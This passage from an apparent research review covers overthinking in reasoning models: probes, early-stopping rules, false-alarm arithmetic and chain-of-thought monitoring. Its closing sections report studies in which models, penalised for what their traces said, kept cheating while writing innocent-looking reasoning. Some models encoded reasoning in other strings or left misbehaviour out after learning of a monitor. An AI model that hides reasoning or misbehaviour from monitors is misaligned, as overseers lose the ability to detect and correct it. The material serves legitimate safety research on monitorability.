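In concreteness training, people who ruminate practise asking how a particular event unfolded and what they could do next, instead of why such things always happen to them. Kargupta and colleagues' guidance is partly similar, because it gives the model a definite sequence of steps for an open-ended problem. On Hitchcock and Frank's account, this should shorten thinking, but the experiment tested accuracy, and whether concrete subgoals end a loop remains untested.

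Metacognitive therapy addresses people's beliefs about thinking, for example that worry prevents harm or is uncontrollable. The controller in *MetaCtrl* also acts on the process of thinking rather than its content. But a person in therapy learns to manage their own thoughts, whereas the reasoning model learns nothing from the controller and would presumably overthink again without it. Value-based rewards are closer to the therapy because they change the model's habits. Nobody has tested whether correcting a model's explicit beliefs about the usefulness of thinking would have the same effect.

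Exposure therapy has people face what they fear without their usual precautions, so that they can find out whether the harm occurs. For example, someone who checks compulsively might lock the door once and walk away. The survey by Yue and colleagues describes a somewhat similar training method, S-GRPO, which interrupts a trace at several points, makes the model answer, and rewards correct answers more the earlier they come. This gives the model practice in stopping without further checks. However, S-GRPO does not involve predicting a harm that the result could then contradict, and exposure has not been tested on an agent that expects disaster.

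### Did psychiatry contribute anything?

Engineers developed most of these methods without clinical theories. Yue and colleagues sort the field into early stopping, compression, adaptive reasoning, changes to internal activity and cooperation between models, none of which requires a theory of worry. Even the concept of the value of computation came to psychology from artificial intelligence, as De Sabbata and colleagues note.

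This objection is largely right about the methods developed so far. Psychiatry could help with diagnosis, because its accounts distinguish between faults that cause the same excessive planning and predict that a treatment for one will fail on another. To test this, researchers could create models with different known faults, try every treatment on each model, and see whether the matched treatment works best. If one general method worked equally well on all of them, the clinical distinctions would have little practical use.

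### When shorter reasoning becomes careless

Training models to reason more briefly can also make their reasoning worse. In the DASH experiments, a simple bonus for short correct answers lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60.5% to 58.5%, and the models trained with it corrected fewer of their own mistakes. Better methods may avoid this. SWAP improved accuracy on hard problems while more than halving the length of the reasoning, and DASH reduced hedging without shortening the traces.

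That reply is convincing for mathematics, where mistakes show up at once, but weaker for checks that prevent rare disasters. Suppose a check lowers the reward by 0.02 but prevents a loss of 100 once in 1,000 runs, an average benefit of 0.1 per run. In a group of 16 otherwise equal answers, there is at least a 98% chance that no disaster occurs, and the answers that skipped the check then score higher. When a disaster occurs, dividing by $\sigma_r$ limits that answer's score to about −3.9, however large the loss. GRPO would therefore tend to remove the check, even though its average benefit is five times the penalty. Developers could include such disasters in training much more often than they happen in use, but a model trained that way might learn to act as if they were likely everywhere.

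## Monitoring reasoning while it runs

A monitor follows a single run and intervenes only if that run seems stuck, whereas training changes a model's behavior on every problem. Monitoring is harder than measuring overthinking in finished traces, where researchers have the whole text and usually the correct answer to the problem, because a monitor has neither. A monitor can read the trace so far, interrupt the model and make it answer, or measure the model's internal activity.

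### Probes for correctness

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something about the model or its answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer a model has just reached is right. They split each reasoning trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model to find the answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. The probes learned to predict this mark from the activity in the reasoning model's last layer at the end of the piece.

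A common score for a probe is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For a distilled Llama 8B, the score was 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe classified 79% of the mathematics answers correctly, but that figure is misleading because about 77% of the answers were right, so labeling every answer right would have been nearly as accurate.

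The probes worked less well on kinds of problems they weren't trained on. One trained on primary-school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Its probability estimates were off by an average of 5 percentage points on primary-school mathematics, but by 25 points on AIME problems. A developer would therefore have to train a probe on problems like the ones it will monitor.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the Llama model at the first answer that the probe rated likely enough to be right. With a threshold of 85%, the model used 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full reasoning. With a threshold of 90%, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. When the model was stopped after a fixed number of answers instead, it was about 5 points less accurate for a similar number of tokens.

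They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but make poor use of that information. If so, some overthinking occurs because the model fails to stop when it already has the information it needs to do so. But they trained the probe on answers labeled right or wrong, so it may combine signals that the model never combines itself, and its success does not prove that the model has its own estimate of error.

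A probe can also predict a model's final answer, right or wrong. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the probe with a second language model that read the trace. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often identify the final answer near the start, long before the second model could. In one trace, the probe was more than 90% confident from the first step, yet the reasoning model went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model improved at more similar rates, which suggests that the reasoning was helping to form the answer.

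Words of doubt partly reflected real uncertainty. Changes of direction, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, made up 4.5% of steps in most of DeepSeek-R1's general-knowledge traces, but 2.0% in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. But these steps did not reliably occur close to shifts in the probe's confidence, so a monitor can't assume that each "wait" marks a change in the model's belief.

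### Predicting length before reasoning begins

The length of a reasoning trace is partly predictable from the question. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict the length from a model's activity after it had read a mathematics problem but before it began reasoning. Predicted and actual lengths correlated at 0.84 in one distilled Qwen model, and above 0.8 in models from 1.5B to 32B parameters.

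Harder problems shifted the models' activity further along a single direction. Steering models along this direction lengthened their reasoning traces, and steering them the opposite way shortened the traces. Steering worked mainly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. Models could reason much less without losing accuracy on general-knowledge questions and the easiest mathematics problems, but shortening the traces generally lowered accuracy on mathematics as a whole.

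Sheng and colleagues suggest using the probe to detect overthinking in advance. It predicted longer traces for questions that they had altered to provoke overthinking than for the originals. But a long trace is not necessarily wasteful. The probe also gives the same prediction for every attempt at a question, so it cannot identify which of fifty attempts will get stuck. It could help a developer choose a model or a budget before a run, but monitoring requires a signal that changes during the run.

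### Rules for stopping early

Interrupting a model regularly to ask for an answer, and stopping once its confidence is high, can lower accuracy. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), this rule scored 44% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 55% for full reasoning. One reason is that some models are overconfident. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) found overconfidence in Qwen3 models, and got better results by checking whether the model ended its reasoning after giving a trial answer.

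Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the model's uncertainty about its answer after every step and look for a lasting change rather than a single confident moment. In their traces, uncertainty stayed high and then dropped sharply, about a third of the way through on easy problems and just over halfway on hard ones. For one model, accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it.

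To detect the drop, they compare how likely the uncertainty at step $i$, written $H_i$, would be after the drop ($f_1$) and before it ($f_0$), and keep a running total of the evidence:

$$S_i=\max\left(0,\;S_{i-1}+\log\frac{f_1(H_i)}{f_0(H_i)}\right).$$

Duan and colleagues used a similar total to predict loops. Here the model stops when $S_i$ reaches a threshold $h$. The average wait before a false alarm is at least about $e^h$ steps if there is no drop, and the delay in detecting a real drop is roughly $h/D$ steps, where $D$ is the average evidence from each step after the drop. If $D$ is 0.5, raising $h$ from 4.6 to 6.9 increases the wait for a false alarm from about 100 steps to 1,000 and adds only about five steps of delay. These approximations are most accurate when $h$ is large.

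Another sign that a model can stop reasoning is that its new steps repeat the meaning of earlier ones. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. Their method, PUMA, uses a small language model to detect steps that add nothing to the previous step. It prompts the reasoning model for an answer at two such steps and stops the run if the answers agree and the model's confidence is high. A distilled Qwen 7B model's accuracy fell by 4.1 points without the repetition test and by 6.5 points without the confidence test.

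The table compares these rules with stopping as soon as successive answers agree, which Min and colleagues also tried.

| Rule | Models and tests | Tokens saved | Accuracy: full reasoning, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe (Zhang and colleagues) | Distilled Llama 8B, mathematics | 24% | 88.6%, 88.2% |
| Final-answer probe (Boppana and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 68% | Keeps 97% of the original accuracy |
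| Final-answer probe (Boppana and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1, graduate science | 50% | Keeps 97% of the original accuracy |
| Lasting drop in uncertainty (Xu and colleagues) | Three models, mathematics and science | About 10% | 64.3%, 63.1% |
| Repetition plus answer check (Min and colleagues) | Five models, mathematics and science | 26% | About the same |
| Successive answers agree (tested by Min and colleagues) | Distilled Qwen 7B, mathematics and science | 82% | 58.0%, 35.1% |

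The savings can't be compared directly, because easy questions leave more waste to remove. Frequent interruptions also use tokens. With an 8B model on the science questions, one confidence rule used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

PUMA also has a fallback for runs that keep repeating themselves late in the trace without passing both checks. It stops them if the best answer so far has at least 80% confidence. In the three models the researchers examined, 53% to 68% of these stops were on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so the fallback mostly saves computation that would not have led to a correct answer.

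### Signals from the formal accounts

The early-stopping rules mostly assume that the model has reached an answer. The accounts of rumination and worry suggest three signals that could also apply to open-ended work.

The first sign to monitor is that checks no longer change the model's confidence. If a probe shows that confidence has levelled off near certainty, the model should stop. If confidence stays at 90% through five checks that find no errors, the model is not updating on the results, and more checks won't help. Confidence is flat in both cases, so a monitor that measured only the change couldn't tell them apart. The monitor should also judge several steps together rather than one at a time.

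Researchers have tested part of this signal. *Self-Verification Dilemma* reports that 85% to 95% of the checks that models made on intermediate results only confirmed them. Its method compares each new check with a record of similar past checks and prompts the model to move on if those checks were nearly always unnecessary. This saved up to 20.3% of tokens while accuracy stayed about the same.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the probability that models internally assigned to the right answer at each step. That probability hardly changed in 90.1% of the steps they classed as continuing after the model had settled on an answer. This is partly true by definition, because they chose those steps for showing little change. Stronger evidence is that replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers. Neither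 study separated unnecessary checks from checks whose results did not register.

A second signal is a growing share of disasters among the outcomes an agent imagines. Gagne and Dayan's account predicts a high share in a planner that judges plans by their worst outcomes, and Sharp's account predicts a rising share if each round of planning makes the agent think of new threats. A high share alone doesn't show a fault, because the danger may be real. A rise is more suspicious when the agent has received no new information, especially if its stated chance of disaster also rises.

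To use this signal, a monitor would have to label each imagined outcome and compare the agent's forecasts with what happened in similar runs. The distress ratings for Gemma and the "desperate" direction in Claude are related, but they measure tone and emotion, and an agent can predict disaster in a calm tone.

The third signal is planning that continues when an action would supply the missing information. For example, a coding agent might write 3,000 tokens about whether a function can return an empty list when a test would settle the question in 50. A monitor could count the tokens since the agent's last observation and use a second model to check whether an available tool would answer the open question. It should not flag planning that precedes an action the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment.

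Cuadron and colleagues' overthinking score includes a version of this signal among other patterns, and it helped predict which of two runs would succeed. But the score was based on the complete record of each run, whereas a live monitor would have to judge from the first part.

### False alarms and base rates

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time if stuck runs are rare. Suppose that 2% of runs are stuck, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of healthy runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are stuck and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 healthy ones. The share of alarms that are right is

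$$\frac{0.02\times0.90}{0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.05}\approx 27\%.$$

Stopping every flagged run would therefore end 18 stuck runs but also interrupt 49 healthy ones. This would be worthwhile only if the benefit of ending a stuck run were at least 2.7 times the loss from interrupting a healthy one. That might be true of short mathematics problems, which a model can try again. It is less likely to be true of an agent that has nearly finished a day's work.

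Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, and the monitor tests a run 20 times with independent errors, it will flag 64% of healthy runs at least once. Only about 3% of the flagged runs would then be stuck, even if the monitor caught every stuck run. To keep false alarms at 5% per run, the rate per test could be no higher than about 0.26%. This is another reason stopping at the first confident answer works badly and keeping a running total of evidence is safer.

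Rarity also makes a detector harder to train. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which describes a learned stopping rule, notes that a trace can run to 32,000 tokens with only one exact stopping point. A detector that never signaled a stop would be right at almost every token. The method instead learns to predict, at each token, whether the final answer has already appeared.

A second test can make alarms much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are independent, it will also flag 16 of the 18 stuck runs but only two or three of the 49 healthy ones, so about 87% of confirmed alarms will be right. If it flags half of the healthy runs because both tests react to the same harmless repetition, only 40% will be right. The two tests should therefore use different evidence, such as the wording of the trace for one and a probe for the other.

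A monitor could also respond to an alarm without stopping the run. It could copy the run and ask the copy for its answer and its reasons for continuing, while the original carries on undisturbed. A false alarm would then waste a little computation but wouldn't cut off good work.

### Whether the trace reflects the computation

Monitors that read the trace depend on how much the text reveals. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the trace to detect a particular behaviour. Evidence for one does not establish the other. For example, a trace could omit most of the computation but still mention a user's hint whenever the hint changed the answer.

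Traces often don't show when a model settled on its answer. Li and colleagues compared when nine models internally settled on the right answer with when it appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps, and most of the mismatches came after the model had settled. The written steps can also be wrong even when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found this was common in school mathematics, especially on harder problems, although nothing in the experiment gave the models an incentive to hide their reasoning.

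So text that looks like deliberation to a monitor of overthinking may not be changing the answer. The monitor could also make the opposite error, because a trace that looks repetitive may accompany useful computation that the words don't describe. Text is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem, as *Reasoning Theater* found with the science questions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a related result that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they can't do without writing out their reasoning.

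### How training can make a trace less informative

Training on the content of a trace can teach a model to change what it writes without changing what it does. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises several examples. When researchers penalised models for writing about cheating, the models kept cheating and produced innocent-looking traces. When they penalised particular strings, models learned to encode the same reasoning in other ways. Models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the trace.

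Rewards for shorter reasoning put pressure on the length of a trace and not directly on its content, and their effects are more mixed. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open models with three kinds of length pressure. They measured faithfulness by how much a trace helped other models predict the first model's answers to related questions:

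$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the trace. If the trace raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, for instance, it provides 12 of the 40 points available, a gain of 30%.

Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Before training, one model based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose levels, and its traces gave glucose as the reason. After training, the traces still named glucose, but the predictions followed it much less reliably, and the gain dropped from 77% to 12%. In one setting, however, the gain rose slightly even though the traces became 65% shorter.

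Monitorability held up better. Even after training had shortened traces by up to 70%, a monitor could usually detect when a user's views had swayed the answer. The exception was extreme compression on medical questions that contained a misleading hint, such as a statement that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the hint in 6% of those from the original Qwen3-8B and 40% of those from the most compressed version, because many of the compressed traces no longer mentioned the hint. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agents on long tasks, where a monitor would be most useful.

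The same risk applies to signs of overthinking. If developers penalized a model for writing "wait" or expressing despair, a monitor that relied on those words would detect fewer problems whether or not the model had fewer. Sofroniew and colleagues have shown that a model pushed towards desperation can cheat more while its reasoning looks composed. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the monitor's scores out of the training reward and by comparing its alarms with evidence that does not depend on the text, such as extra tokens that leave the answer unchanged. They can also train models directly for openness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) develops methods to make traces reveal when a change to the input has influenced the answer.
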